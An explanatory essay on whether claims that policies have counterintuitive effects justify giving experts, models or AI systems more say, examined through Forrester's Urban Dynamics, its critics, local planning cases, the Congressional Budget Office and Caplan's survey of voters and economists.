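# Counterintuitive-policy claims as a justification for rule by experts and AI systems

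## What is a counterintuitive-policy claim, and how can it become a claim to authority?

A counterintuitive-policy claim is a claim that a policy's real effect is the opposite of what most people expect, or very different from it. Suppose a government caps the price of bread to help the poor. Suppliers divert flour to other products, some bread goes to the black market, and the average price people pay may end up higher than before. This example comes from the economist Hirschman's *Two Hundred Years of Reactionary Rhetoric* (1988), a lecture on how opponents of reform have argued since the French Revolution. Hirschman adds that such effects are not certain. A minimum wage might reduce employment, but it might also increase employment by raising productivity.

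An authority claim goes further, holding that because intuition is wrong about some matter, a particular person, body or machine should have more say over the decision. Taken far enough, this leads to technocracy, government in which technical experts decide or their findings settle the outcome. Epistocracy is a broader term for any arrangement that gives people more political power because they know more. People can accept a claim about how a policy affects bread prices without accepting a claim about who should choose the policy, but the two are often made together. The best-known modern case dates from 1971, when the engineer Jay Forrester argued from computer simulations that well-meant social programs were making American cities worse. Governments and citizens can now get surprising policy advice from AI systems too, which raises the same question of whether the adviser should have more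 say over the decision.

Counterintuitive claims come in several kinds. Hirschman distinguishes the claim that a reform will backfire (the "perversity thesis") from the claim that it will change nothing (the "futility thesis"), and notes that it is hard to argue both about the same reform. The reverse of the perversity thesis is the claim that a measure that looks harsh will do good. Hirschman accepts that policies sometimes backfire, but thinks this happens far less often than people say. He adds that unintended effects can be welcome and that some policies have hardly any. These points are a good reason for caution, but they don't establish how often policies backfire.

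### Feedback and system dynamics

Forrester's version of the claim depends on feedback loops, in which an action changes a condition and the changed condition alters the next action. Someone filling a bathtub, for example, watches the water rise and closes the tap as it nears the top. *The Prophet of Unintended Consequences*, a 2005 profile of Forrester in strategy+business, uses this example and also describes an electronics manufacturer that kept losing market share. To protect itself against downturns, the company hired factory workers only once it had a large backlog of orders. This slowed deliveries, so customers left and orders fell, which made managers even more cautious about hiring. Their caution was causing the drop in orders they wanted to guard against. Forrester advised the company to keep a steady workforce through the dips and build up inventory.

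System dynamics is Forrester's method of simulating a firm or a society as quantities linked by such loops. It has two kinds of variable. Levels, or stocks, are quantities that accumulate: cash, houses, residents. Rates, or flows, are what change them. At each small step of time the computer works out the rates from the current levels, and then updates every level:

new level = old level + (inflow − outflow) × length of the step

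The simulation repeats this for as many simulated years as the modeler wants. One loop is easy to follow mentally, but a city has many, they act with delays, and a small change can have a large effect or none. As a result, the system's response often defeats a well-intentioned intervention, which Sterman (2002) calls "policy resistance" in *System Dynamics*.

### From surprise to power in five steps

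Take a city that plans to build cheap housing for its poorest residents. The complete argument, from a surprising result to a transfer of power, goes like this:

1. People expect the housing to help the poor.
2. A simulation shows that it leaves them worse off.
3. Human intuition misleads about this whole class of systems, so the mistake is no accident.
4. Objections that come from intuition therefore carry little weight.
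5. Therefore the people with the model should decide, or officials should cut the debate short.

Each step needs its own support. Researchers have to ask people what they expect, and the answers may weaken the claim, because some supporters of a policy know about its side effects and accept them. Determining whether the housing does harm requires evidence from cities, including tests of the model against their history. Whether intuition fails across a whole class of systems is a question for psychology, and answering it takes more than one surprising simulation. It requires many cases and a comparison between people who have models and people who don't.

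Forrester (1970) offered some evidence on intuition in *Social Systems Analysis*, a report for the Science Council of Canada. He described an exercise in a graduate course he taught. Over six weeks, the students helped build a simulation of a young technology company that grew strongly but ran into a severe crisis every five to seven years. They knew every assumption in it. They then had another six weeks to find policies that would soften the crises, and could try anything they liked on a computer. After about fifty changes, including several that multiplied or divided numbers in the simulation by five or more, nobody had made a substantial difference.

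This is an anecdote from the teacher, with no comparison group. If it is typical, it suggests that knowing every part of a system is not enough to steer it. It also suggests, less conveniently for modelers, that having the model did not qualify the students to run the company, since they failed even with the model in front of them and in their second term of training in the method.

Even if the first three steps are true (people expect the housing to help, it does harm, and intuition is poor at this kind of problem), the last two can still be false.

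A resident may object that people move to the neighborhood because their relatives live there, and would come whether or not the city built anything. This challenges one of the model's assumptions, and Forrester himself gives a reason to take it seriously. He thought people generally see their own surroundings accurately and understand local decisions well enough, but misjudge the overall behavior those decisions add up to, a view he restated later in *The Next Great Frontier*. If he is right, intuition about the parts is good evidence, and a modeler who dismisses it is discarding the material the model is built from.

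Another resident may believe the forecast but object to the harm the policy would do. England had such a dispute in the 1830s. Critics of poor relief had argued for decades that it encouraged idleness and so produced the poverty it was supposed to relieve. In 1834 Parliament made the workhouse the only form of assistance, with conditions harsh enough to deter people from asking for it. Within a few years people were demonstrating and rioting against the law. According to Hirschman, they came to see that losing community and common decency could be worse than the idleness the law was meant to cure. A correct forecast about idleness would not have answered their objection, because they disagreed about what mattered most.

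Someone can also take the fourth step in a way that makes the argument self-sealing, by counting disagreement as further evidence that it is right. For example, they might tell a critic who thinks the housing will help that this belief just shows how unreliable intuition is about cities. No objection could count against such an argument, so the person making it is no longer responding to evidence.

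Modelers need intuition too. In the procedure that Forrester laid out for the Canadians, improbable behavior in an early simulation suggests a flaw in the model, and the modeler revises the equations. Later, when the modeler is testing policies, improbable behavior may count as a discovery. To an outsider, the error and the discovery look the same. Comparison with real cities helps distinguish them, but someone still has to judge which results are too implausible to accept.

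A city that finds the objections weak still has many options besides handing over the decision. It can hire a second modeler with different assumptions, build in one district and watch what happens, or spend a year explaining the result. Political philosophers dispute whether knowing better ever gives anyone a right to rule, and a housing simulation can't settle that.

### What Forrester told Congress

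Forrester designed control systems for radar antennas and gun mounts during the Second World War, then led the team that built MIT's first general-purpose digital computer. He moved to MIT's management school in 1956 and spent a decade simulating companies. In 1968 John Collins, a former mayor of Boston, took the office next door, and their conversations led to *Urban Dynamics* (1969), a book that simulates how a city grows and decays. Forrester testified about this work on October 7, 1970, before the Subcommittee on Urban Growth of the House Committee on Banking and Currency. *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (Forrester, 1971) grew out of that testimony and is the classic statement of the first three steps.

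Its basic theme is that the human mind is not adapted to interpreting how social systems behave. On this account, people never needed to understand systems with many interacting feedback loops as they evolved, so they learn about cause and effect from simple systems, where the cause of a problem is usually close to the symptom. In a complex system, the apparent cause nearby is often another symptom.

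Forrester had a good answer to the objection that nobody knows enough about society to model it. Everyone who passes a law already uses a model, the informal picture in their head of what the law will do, which he called a mental model. A mental model of a city contains only some selected ideas about it. The choice is therefore always between models, and it is odd to say that we know enough to enact a housing program but too little to simulate it.

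That answers anyone who rejects formal models outright, but it doesn't show that a particular formal model is better than a particular mental one. For this, Forrester relied on two contrasts. First, mental models are vague and incomplete, and they shift in the course of a single conversation, while a computer model has to state every assumption explicitly. Two people can agree on a law without ever discovering that they have quite different assumptions about how it will work. The second contrast mattered more to him. Even when a mental model has the right parts, people draw the wrong conclusions from it. Forrester reported that when he adjusted a simulation until one person fully agreed with each of its assumptions, it usually behaved in a way that person had not expected. A computer, he wrote, traces the consequences of a given set of assumptions "without doubt or error."

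This is true, but certainty about what follows from a model's assumptions doesn't make the assumptions themselves any more certain. Later in the same article, Forrester presents a model of the whole world, which he had prepared for the Club of Rome, a private group of about fifty people concerned with global trends. In the model, the death rate doubles if pollution reaches 20 times its 1970 level and rises tenfold if it reaches 60 times that level. A computer will apply this rule perfectly, but in 1970 nobody had any experience of a world with 60 times the pollution, so the tenfold figure was a guess, and the model's output depends on that guess. In the model's basic run, the quality of life has fallen far enough by 2020 to stop population growth. The actual world population was still growing in 2020 and has continued to grow since.

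Forrester understood the distinction. He said that the assumptions in a computer model may at first be no more correct than the ones people use intuitively, and he told the Canadians that there is no way to prove a model of a social system correct. When the libertarian magazine *Reason* reprinted the article in two parts, its editors cautioned readers that the results described the model and not necessarily the world. Critics still thought he relied too heavily on his results. In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a RAND critique of the world model's assumptions, Allen (1975) concluded that Forrester and his colleague Dennis Meadows generally overstated the case for it as a policy tool.

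The urban results were the ones that bore directly on Congress. Forrester had simulated four common programs for depressed inner cities:

- creating jobs, either by busing unemployed people to the suburbs or by having the government employ them
- training for the lowest-income group
- federal money for the city
- building low-cost housing

Forrester reported that all four programs ranged from neutral to detrimental by almost any standard, including the long-run condition of the city's poor. (His 1995 revision said "highly detrimental" and dropped the "almost.") He was therefore making both futility and perversity claims about the set of programs, though perhaps not about any single one.

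Forrester's main example was housing. He argued that cheap housing draws poor people into the city until there are far more of them than jobs, and living standards have sunk low enough to cancel out the attraction of the housing. By then the area is too poor to maintain all its buildings, some of which stand empty while others are overcrowded. The buildings also occupy land that employers could have used. As conditions get worse, people demand more cheap housing, and the cycle starts again. Forrester concluded that the city should instead have less low-income housing and give the land to industry. He maintained that this need not drive out the people already living there.

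Each link in this chain is plausible but needs checking, including whether poor families choose a city for its housing and whether employers move onto the cleared land. A computer can calculate what follows if these assumptions are true. Officials, residents and other modelers soon commented at length on whether they are.

### Open models, short time

Forrester seems to have wanted the public to take part in policy decisions. He valued computer models partly because they bring hidden assumptions into the open, where people can debate them. He described the language of such a model as one that almost anyone could understand, whatever their education, and he expected the subject to reach secondary schools within a decade or two, as basic physics had. In the Canadian report he wrote that putting a policy into practice often meant going back through every stage of the analysis with the people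 it would affect. He also left room there for disagreement about goals, since people could use a simulation to see what each policy leads to and then argue about which result they wanted.

Stating assumptions lets readers check a claim, as one of Forrester's own calculations shows. He supposed that each person in an advanced country puts 10 to 20 times as much load on the environment as a person in a poor one, and that the poor countries have four times as many people. If the poor countries caught up with the United States, he wrote, the world's total load could rise tenfold. The 1995 revision changed this to 40 times. But if catching up means reaching the advanced-country load he gave, the total rises only about fourfold, because the rich countries' share is already large. (With one unit of people in rich countries and four in poor ones, the load goes from between 14 and 24 to between 50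 and 100.) A 40-fold rise would require Americans to pollute far more than people in other rich countries. Readers can work this out because Forrester gave the numbers. The miscalculation also shows that an expert working without the computer has the same mental limits as other people.

Several runs of Forrester's world model end in disaster. In one, population falls to a sixth of its peak within 20 years. Forrester found that the model avoids this if, starting in 1970, the normal rate of capital investment is cut by 40 percent, normal food production by 20 percent, the birth rate and pollution by 50 percent each, and the use of natural resources by 75 percent. ("Normal" refers to settings in the model. The actual rates still change with conditions.) Population then levels off, and the quality of life rises by about half.

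Producing less food to make people better off is a highly counterintuitive policy. Forrester thought the public was unlikely to accept the cuts in investment and agriculture without extensive study and years of argument, "perhaps more years than are available."

That half-sentence creates the pressure toward an authority claim. If catastrophe is near and the remedy takes longer to explain than the time remaining, explaining it starts to seem dispensable. The pressure increases with another of his general findings, that policies which help in the long run often make things worse at first, perhaps for five or ten years. Voters who tried such a policy would see things get worse, as predicted, for longer than most politicians stay in office. During that time the policy would not be checkable, meaning that people could not test whether it was right without trusting its source, because a bad policy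 would look the same.

Forrester told the Canadians that the counterintuitive nature of complex systems raises "disturbing questions about the democratic process," since a public consensus based on misleading experience is likely to make things worse. His answer was to educate the public, and he did not propose rule by modelers in either that report or the 1971 article. He asked Canada to fund about four research groups of five people each for five years, with one group probably inside the government. According to *strategy+business*, he was impatient with how long it took to explain his results, which for *Urban Dynamics* was three to five hours per audience. But he also disliked command hierarchies, and in 1965 he had argued that companies should replace theirs with individual responsibility and a free flow of information.

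Hirschman judged the article much more severely, as a good example of what the French call "intellectual terrorism." He complained that Forrester first tells readers they have little chance of understanding their own society, then presents the computer specialist as the only person who can. He also took the article's lesson to be that any attempt to improve society makes it worse. That is unfair, because Forrester believed that social systems have a few sensitive points where the right change does a lot of good, and he thought improvement was possible at little or no cost. The complaint about specialists is harder to dismiss. Forrester called his approach easy to understand but difficult to practice, and compared full training in it to that of a transplant surgeon, with something like first aid for everyone else. Citizens with that basic training can perhaps read the equations, but they would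 need the full training to build a rival model showing that the equations are wrong. One of Forrester's former students later raised the same worry. Sterman (1985), in *A Skeptic's Guide to Computer Models*, asked whether ordinary people could ever gain access to modeling or whether it would remain the magic of "a technical priesthood."

### Degrees of authority

"More say" can mean very different amounts of power. An adviser can tell the city council that cheap housing will backfire, but the council can still do as it likes. Someone who sets the agenda chooses which options the council considers, and so may keep a housing program from ever coming up for a vote. A body with a veto can stop the program but can't replace it, while a body with the power to decide can do both. An argument strong enough to justify one of these powers may be much too weak to justify the next. A surprising result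 from a decent model is plainly enough to justify a hearing. Justifying a veto would require showing that the model's errors do less damage than the council's, and a simulation of housing doesn't compare those two institutions.

An adviser's real power can also exceed its formal power. If the council follows its adviser every time because it can't judge the reasons, the adviser is in effect deciding. Deference means accepting advice because of who or what gave it, without judging the reasons oneself. It is often sensible, and most people defer to their doctors. Deference to machines has a characteristic failure called automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. Such habits could add up to the gradual disempowerment that some writers on AI fear, in which people lose influence over the economy, the state and culture as AI systems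 take over their work there, without anyone having voted for it.

On this scale, Forrester was an adviser who wanted to be a teacher, but one line in the Canadian report goes further. After warning against experimenting blindly on cities, he wrote that real-life experiments should be limited to those that at least show promise in the laboratory, meaning in a simulation. This is reasonable advice for a careful mayor, but if governments had to follow it, whoever built the simulation would have a veto, since no program could go ahead until it had done well in their model. Forrester never suggested making it a rule, and he didn't discuss who would check the model if somebody did.

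## What happened when officials, residents and critics confronted Urban Dynamics?

Forrester wanted advisers for *Urban Dynamics* who had worked in cities and struggled with them, and who could give up half a day a week, probably for months. Collins, the former mayor of Boston, told him, "They'll be here on Wednesday afternoon." Forrester recalls in *The Beginning of System Dynamics*, adapted from a 1989 speech, that Collins could call almost anybody in Boston politics or business and get their Wednesday afternoons for a year. *The Engineers and the Urban System, 1968-1974*, an MIT thesis (Wood, 2012), describes the group as real-estate developers and businessmen who had helped Collins redevelop Boston. They thought a city's leaders should do everything in their power to sustain economic growth, and they had a poor opinion of the War on Poverty, President Johnson's programs for the poor.

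Neither account mentions a tenant of low-cost housing among the advisers, though such housing became the book's main target. According to Wood, Forrester used no empirical evidence to build the model and relied on Collins to verify its accuracy. He also asked Collins what an ideal city would be like, and kept adjusting the model until he found a combination of policies that produced one. Collins therefore helped shape the assumptions and also judged whether they were right.

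The finished model had nine levels and 22 rates, covering industry, housing and population. It was small enough to study on paper, but running it required a mainframe computer and someone who knew the modeling language.

Forrester hoped to build a national consensus around *Urban Dynamics*. *Questioning Forrester's Ethics* (Clancy and Zaini, 2024), a reassessment by two researchers in his field, describes the plan he drew up soon after the book. It included week-long seminars for 500 people at a time and sweeping changes to tax rules, city ordinances and state constitutions. The modelers would invite criticism, adopt the suggestions that were "valid" and dispel concerns that were "not relevant." Presumably they would also have decided which criticisms were which.

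### The official from Harlem

Soon after *Urban Dynamics* came out, Forrester taught two sessions of a four-week management course for senior officials from large cities. He said the first went worse than any other lecture he had given. One of the officials, a Black member of New York's city government from Harlem, rejected everything Forrester said, and the group sided with him. The official called the argument "just another way to trample on the rights of the poor people," and said that anyone who ignored the conflict between Black and white people was ignoring the urban problem. When Forrester told him that inner cities had too much low-cost housing, he replied that Harlem certainly did not.

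An hour into the second session, the official began asking questions instead of attacking. He then asked for a third session and got the course administrators to schedule it. Later he came to Forrester's office, invited him to address colleagues in New York, and said that the city's problem was economic, not racial. He had brought a report on how much housing stood empty in each borough and how fast owners were abandoning it. Two years later, a journalist called the official at Forrester's suggestion and reported back that the official thought the people in Boston had "the only solution" to the urban problem. Forrester estimated that the official had been exposed to urban dynamics for a total of five hours.

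If the story is accurate, it shows that a capable and hostile listener can come to accept a counterintuitive-policy claim and still believe it two years later. But Forrester is the only source, and he was speaking twenty years afterward. He doesn't say what the rest of the group concluded or how many other hostile listeners stayed hostile, so we can't tell how often five hours was enough to persuade someone.

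The official's report on empty buildings is also weak evidence that Forrester was right about housing. It came from outside the model, and it fits his explanation that "too much" housing meant more than the local economy could support. But buildings also stand empty where banks refuse to lend for repairs. And a count of empty buildings can't show whether new cheap housing would draw in more poor people than the city could employ, which was the other half of Forrester's claim.

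The official's change of mind about race is harder to justify. Clancy and Zaini explain that Forrester folded prejudice and racial grouping into a constant because he judged that they did not change in ways that mattered to the problem. A simulation built this way can't show that race is unimportant, because the modeler has already assumed it. In an appendix, Forrester did test what happens when wealthier areas turn Black residents away. More unemployed and low-skilled people became concentrated in aging housing, which suggests that the official's first view was at least partly right. Forrester reports no answer to the official's moral objection.

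In *Learning through System Dynamics as Preparation for the 21st Century*, a talk to schoolteachers and others interested in teaching system dynamics, Forrester (1994) said he had "a unique power and influence" at conferences on cities because he could talk for 20 minutes without contradicting himself. He said other speakers could not, because they had never worked out what their assumptions implied. He added that a person can be perfectly consistent and still be wrong or irrelevant.

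An audience can't find out in 20 minutes whether poor families really move to a city for its housing. Listeners who can't test such assumptions are likely to judge a speaker by consistency, which they can notice in that time, and a computer model gives its owner a large advantage in being consistent.

### The committee that could not run the model

Forrester's group wanted the endorsement of the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which could have given the model official standing. HUD granted $210,000 for a two-year validation of the model and set up an advisory committee of experts from universities and city governments to judge the results. The main account of what followed is *Urban Dynamics: The First Fifty Years* (1995) by Louis Alfeld, who directed MIT's urban dynamics programs from 1970 to 1975. Alfeld says that HUD insisted on including some of the group's harshest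 critics on the committee.

The modelers and HUD disagreed about who had the burden of proof. The modelers asked the committee to suggest alternative hypotheses for them to test in the model. HUD replied that if the committee found a hypothesis weak but didn't correct it, that was no evidence the hypothesis should stand. The committee's members had trained in econometrics, which estimates relationships statistically from data, and they wanted published data or solid research behind each relationship in the model. Alfeld says they "essentially rejected everything." Forrester wrote to HUD that many of its objections rested on practices from other kinds of modeling that did not apply in the same way to his.

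HUD was right that a critic can find a claim unproven without having a better one. Forrester's best counterargument, which he made to Congress, was that officials who reject a computer model fall back on a mental model that nobody has tested either. That argument carries some weight when a city must decide this year whether to build. But HUD was considering whether to endorse a planning tool for cities in general, so it could reasonably ask for a better reason than the lack of an alternative.

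Experiments might have settled some of this, but the committee's members couldn't test their own hypotheses on the mainframe and would not rely on the modelers to interpret the model for them. Their refusal made sense, because only the people whose work they were judging could operate the model. It also meant that they never saw for themselves which of their objections affected the results. Alfeld complains that they had neither the time nor the inclination to study system dynamics, but he was a party to the dispute, and the members might have disagreed. In the end HUD judged that the group had nothing to offer.

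Alfeld hoped that desktop computers and better interfaces would solve the problem of access. A later case suggests that they solve only part of it, because people can run a model without understanding why it responds as it does. IBM worked with the city of Portland and other local participants on a system dynamics model to inform the city's plan, and gave the public a good interface for running it. Stephens, Müller and colleagues (2016), in *Innovating and Inventing for Sustainable Cities*, report that the model remained a black box to people who had not been closely involved in building it, and that it had little or no influence on the city's strategy. They are consultants developing their own city simulator, so they have a reason to find fault with IBM's, though they are generally enthusiastic about system dynamics.

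### What the critics objected to

Many reviewers of *Urban Dynamics* complained about its evidence. Aaron Fleisher, a professor of urban planning at MIT, wrote that Forrester had cited no data for how the parts of the model interact, and called the book "entirely groundless." The political scientist Ida Hoos argued that Forrester judged some policies better than others without explaining why. If she was right, the final step of his method relied on the intuition that the method was meant to correct.

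Forrester argued that people should judge a model by how useful it is compared with the alternatives, and should check its assumptions against whatever information exists and its results against the real system. His team had trouble meeting this sensible standard. They changed a few of the model's parameters so that it reproduced the historical growth of Lowell, an old mill town in Massachusetts. But Alfeld says that, apart from census figures for population and a few newspaper stories, they had no hard data to show whether it also reproduced the history of housing and jobs.

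In an internal MIT memo of 1970, Barney partly answered the objection about values. He asked whom the recommended policies were best for, and conceded that the book did not explicitly discuss values. He found two implicit ones: a solution should last for decades, and it should help the "underemployed," the model's lowest-income group, to move up. Many people would accept both, but a family that needs a home this winter may reasonably care less about whether a solution lasts for decades. Readers of the book had no way to see that Forrester had made this choice for them.

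Garry Brewer had been asking for a more systematic way to judge such models. In *Evaluation and Innovation in Urban Research*, Brewer (1970) examined two earlier policy simulations and found technical and theoretical problems, as well as salesmanship. In *Policy Analysis by Computer Simulation*, Brewer and Hall (1972) reviewed Forrester's *Urban Dynamics* and its critics, and thought that none of the critics had given a balanced appraisal. In their view, economists had taken the book as an affront to established theory, while planners had welcomed Forrester as someone who liked to simplify the world as they did. Policymakers liked some of the book's messages but understood little beyond the stories in its graphs.

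Their own most damaging finding concerned the model's sensitivity to small changes in its assumptions. Minor changes to several relationships and a few parameters could produce results quite different from the ones on which Forrester had based his advice. If a small change in an uncertain number reverses a recommendation, whoever picks the number is in effect picking the policy. An official who looks only at the graphs cannot know that there was a choice.

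The model's results also depended on where its boundary was drawn. Forrester had represented one city in a "limitless environment" that could supply or absorb any number of people. A 1972 comparison of three versions of the model produced different results for each. With a single city, clearing housing was the only tested program that reduced urban poverty. When every city in the country applied the programs, job training also reduced it, but providing jobs still did not. In a version with both cities and suburbs, providing jobs could reduce it. James Hester, from the same MIT urban laboratory as Forrester, also reported that his own research invalidated Forrester's specific policy conclusions.

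Forrester's successors replied by adding suburbs to the model and dividing the city into as many as 16 zones. Clancy and Zaini report that the general theory survived, with aging buildings still leading to decline, but that plans limited to one area could appear to succeed there while harming others. Alfeld eventually conceded something similar, writing that the revival policy assumed a city could take in poor people, give them skills and income, and send them out into a country with room for them. He thought late twentieth-century America was already full, so urban revival "may well be a dream."

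By then many planners had lost confidence in large models. In 1973 Douglass Lee published "Requiem for Large-Scale Models" in the main American planning journal. *Seductions of Sim* (Starr 1994), an essay on simulation games and government, describes the consensus forming at the time that the modelers had overreached, because neither their theories nor their data were good enough for the predictions they attempted. This criticism was about the modelers' competence, and it applied equally to models with unsurprising results.

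Wood argues that Urban Dynamics caused such controversy because of its "implicitly undemocratic premise" that only experts who used Forrester's method should decide the future of the city. In this report's terms, Wood is accusing Forrester of making an authority claim. The reviews he quotes only weakly support this explanation, since most of them concern missing evidence, although one reviewer did compare Forrester to a founder of the Technocracy movement of the 1930s. In the strongest passage Wood quotes from the book, Forrester says that when people rely on intuition to fix a complex social system, their answers "will be wrong most of the time." This may encourage people to hand decisions over to modelers, but Forrester doesn't say there that they should.

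In the 1994 talk, however, Forrester said that problems such as inflation and war were too serious to leave to "self-appointed experts." He expected that citizens in the twenty-first century would be able to inspect the models behind proposed policies, and he wanted schools to teach them to press the proponents to justify their conclusions. After the book appeared, one of his students spent a year leading discussions with a group from Boston's Black community to add many aspects of education to the model. Wood's account is better supported on what happened in practice, since hardly anyone outside Forrester's circle could use the model in 1969.

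The historian Kevin Baker revived the political criticism in *Model Metropolis* (2019), an essay in Logic magazine on Forrester's influence on the computer game SimCity. Glitch, a software company's blog, quotes him as saying that Forrester's simulated city had "no neighborhoods, no parks, no roads, no suburbs, and no racial or ethnic conflicts." Baker also thought Forrester's method encouraged governments to leave cities alone. BatesLine's *Logic Mag* (2019), a blog post answering Baker, accepts this reading but argues that Forrester was closer to the truth, because planners in the 1960s had destroyed neighborhoods that grew up under looser rules.

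Both of them make Forrester sound more hands-off than he was. He recommended that the city demolish 5 percent of its most deteriorated housing each year and offer incentives to new businesses. That much demolition is a large intervention, and it resembles the clearance that BatesLine objects to. It also makes the model's omission of neighborhoods more serious than Baker's list suggests, because a model without neighborhoods can't measure what residents lose when one disappears.

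### Lowell, Boston and Concord

While HUD's committee was rejecting the model, Lowell's political leaders embraced it. Unemployment there was stuck at 12 percent, and old mills and factories covered nearly all the land. Alfeld's group advised the city to save all land that could produce jobs. The owner of a vacant factory had let the school board use it rent-free as a high school for a year, then offered to sell it to the board at a bargain price. The board refused and moved the classes out, arguing publicly that the school would keep new industry from using the building. Six months later Wang Industries bought the factory and brought in 1,000 jobs.

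This is the best result in Alfeld's account, though people could see without a computer model that a town short of jobs might keep a factory for a manufacturer. Alfeld acknowledges that many outside factors affected Lowell's decisions and that no one could clearly isolate the model's effect, but he writes that the people who worked there "know that it did" help. The city's leaders were less interested than HUD in whether the model had helped. They wanted a way to agree on what to do, and according to Alfeld the model's logic helped them do so.

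In Boston the modelers had less success. A $50,000 foundation grant paid for a series of lunches in 1973 and 1974, where several dozen business leaders, officials, academics and planners discussed the city's new ten-year plan. The Boston Redevelopment Authority, the city's planning agency, circulated a paper before each lunch, and Alfeld's group attached a commentary on the long-run consequences. The group warned that the plan would create well-paid office jobs for suburban commuters and leave poorer residents in old housing without suitable work. It proposed expanding lower-income employment and repairing the old housing rather than demolishing it on a large scale, since the housing stood in established ethnic neighborhoods and there was little prospect of clearing it.

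The agency defended its plan, and the project failed. Alfeld blames his own group for trying to change everything at once and for criticizing instead of offering acceptable options. He believes events proved the warning right. Even if he is right, the agency kept the power to decide throughout, and all it had to do with the commentaries was reply to them over lunch.

The theory had its clearest effect in Concord, a well-off town of 15,000 people outside Boston where both Forrester and Alfeld lived. In late 1972 several prominent residents asked Forrester whether urban dynamics could help them control the town's growth. Alfeld joined their informal committee and was soon leading discussions every two weeks with what he called "a group of urban conservationists who wanted a tool to stop growth."

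They started with very simple models that had only two levels. The main idea was relative attractiveness. If people can move freely, no place stays more attractive than others for long, because newcomers keep arriving until something makes it worse. The residents therefore had to choose what they would allow to get worse. They were willing to put up with narrow roads, crowded shops and few town services in return for good schools, woodland views, reasonable taxes and houses that their sons and daughters could afford.

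In the models they could not have all of this. Under every option, limiting housing stopped growth but also sent prices "sky-high." The town limited housing anyway, buying building lots along scenic roads and restricting the expansion of utilities. By 1990 the population had risen only to 16,500. A three-bedroom house on a quarter-acre lot, which had sold for $42,500 in 1970, was worth over $300,000. Alfeld comments that this was not too high a price for stopping growth, "particularly when only the newcomers paid it."

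Part of the increase was ordinary inflation, and Alfeld gives no figures for neighboring towns, so it's unclear how much the restrictions added. The higher prices also affected residents' families, not just newcomers. Residents had wanted their children to be able to afford homes in Concord, but a grown child looking for a first house faces the same prices as a stranger. Alfeld himself says that few young families could move in and that the town "turned gray."

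In some ways this was a good example of citizens using a model, because the participants understood the small models, argued about them and learned of the main drawback before they acted. But they were a few influential people with free evenings, and Alfeld doesn't mention anyone on the committee who spoke for the families that the policy would keep out. The people who already had the power to exclude those families got a better argument for doing so from the model. The families had no vote in Concord, so the model didn't take a decision away from them.

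Alfeld used the theory differently in two later projects. In 1975 he became planning director of Marlborough, a city of 30,000, and drew up a plan that followed urban dynamics in almost every respect, but he never mentioned the theory or any simulation. The city council, both local newspapers and every citizens' group supported the plan, which included repairing streets, inspecting buildings and buying up woodland. Residents could judge these proposals by the ordinary reasons he gave, so nobody was deferring to a computer, but they had no chance to ask about HUD's verdict on the theory behind the plan.

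At Palm Coast in Florida, starting in 1980, the client was a developer owned by the conglomerate ITT. The state wanted affordable housing built from the start, but the company wanted a model to help convince officials that enough homes would become affordable anyway as the new town aged over fifty years. Work on the model intensified before hearings and lapsed once the company had its building permits. Alfeld says the company's planners spent long sessions trying out different assumptions, but he doesn't say that the state's officials, who had to decide whether to believe the result, had the same opportunity.

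### How far authority moved

*Urban Dynamics* did more to change decisions in Concord than in Washington, though it had an admirer in the White House. Daniel Patrick Moynihan, President Nixon's adviser on urban affairs, wrote to Forrester in February 1969 to invite him to talk to his staff, and circulated the book among his colleagues. That October, Moynihan said in a speech that federal programs had relied on "common sense" in an area where it can be notoriously misleading.

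Wood suspects that Moynihan was interested in Forrester's conclusions and not in how he had reached them, because the administration was looking for reasons to undo Johnson's programs. Others also seem to have judged the book by its conclusions. Reason's *The Limits of "Urban Dynamics"*, an early review, observed that liberals damned it for questioning programs they cherished, while some libertarians championed it because it seemed to support what they already believed. Baker connects Forrester's work to the administration's policy of "benign neglect" and to cuts in services for poor city dwellers. The letter and the speech show that a senior official found the argument useful, but not that it changed the administration's decisions.

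No agency gave the modelers a formal role that lasted. MIT's urban laboratory closed in 1974 for lack of money, and its director, Charles Miller, said that experts would not solve this kind of problem. Britton Harris, a leading advocate of urban modeling, told Starr that Forrester's model had little influence on urban planning. Stephens and colleagues found no city where the work had become established.

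Starr's essay describes a model that did influence policy in Washington. He had worked at the White House on President Clinton's health plan. When he criticized an assumption in the simulation that the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) was likely to use to estimate the plan's cost, a colleague told him, "Don't waste your breath." The CBO would not change its model, so "policy would have to adjust." The exchange reminded Starr of his eleven-year-old daughter, who had answered his complaints about SimCity by saying that this was just how the game worked.

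The CBO's power came from Congress, which had adopted budget rules to restrain its own spending and needed a single official forecast to apply them. Officials designing a program then had to ask whether its savings were "scoreable," meaning whether the CBO would count them. The CBO couldn't veto a bill, but an unfavorable answer could kill a proposal. Starr thought the office's director might be as powerful as any member of Congress.

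He had helped write the Clinton plan, which the CBO was judging, so he had reason to resent the office's influence. But he said that official models were more open to scrutiny than private ones, that professional standards limited political manipulation, and that some of the office's assumptions helped the plan, such as treating its caps on insurance premiums as completely effective. He objected that few people in the debate could understand what was inside the model, and that the results often depended on its makers' assumptions.

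Forrester spent hours trying to convince each audience of a surprising result, and most audiences could still ignore him. Congress had agreed to use the Congressional Budget Office's numbers before knowing what they would be, so the office didn't have to surprise or persuade anyone.

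## Does knowing better about policy give anyone the right to decide?

Congress chose to rely on its budget office, but some writers think knowledge can justify a shift in power even if no one has agreed to it. They argue that if voters are predictably wrong about what policies do, everyone has to live under the laws that result, so it may be right to give those voters less say.

### Do voters make the same mistakes?

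The economist Bryan Caplan has better evidence for this view than Forrester, who relied on a story about one class of students. Caplan used the 1996 Survey of Americans and Economists on the Economy, in which 1,510 randomly chosen members of the public and 250 PhD economists specializing in domestic policy answered the same questions. He analyzed 37 of the questions in *Sociotropes, Systematic Bias, and Political Failure* (2002) and found large gaps between the two groups' answers.

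The economists might have disagreed with the public because they were richer, more secure in their jobs or further to the right, rather than because they knew more. To test this, Caplan built a statistical model that predicted each person's answers from whether they were an economist and from their income, job security, education, party, ideology, race, age and sex. He then estimated how a typical member of the public would answer with an economist's training and everything else unchanged. Political scientists use a similar method to estimate the views of an "enlightened public", which has the same demographics as the real one but much more knowledge.

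The table gives some results for questions about why the economy was not doing better. A score of 2 means a major reason, 1 a minor reason and 0 not a reason.

| Suggested reason | Public | Economists | Typical member of the public (estimate) | Same person with economics training (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign aid is too high | 1.53 | 0.14 | 1.58 | 0.46 |
| Business profits are too high | 1.27 | 0.18 | 1.33 | 0.40 |
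| There are too many immigrants | 1.23 | 0.22 | 1.19 | 0.49 |
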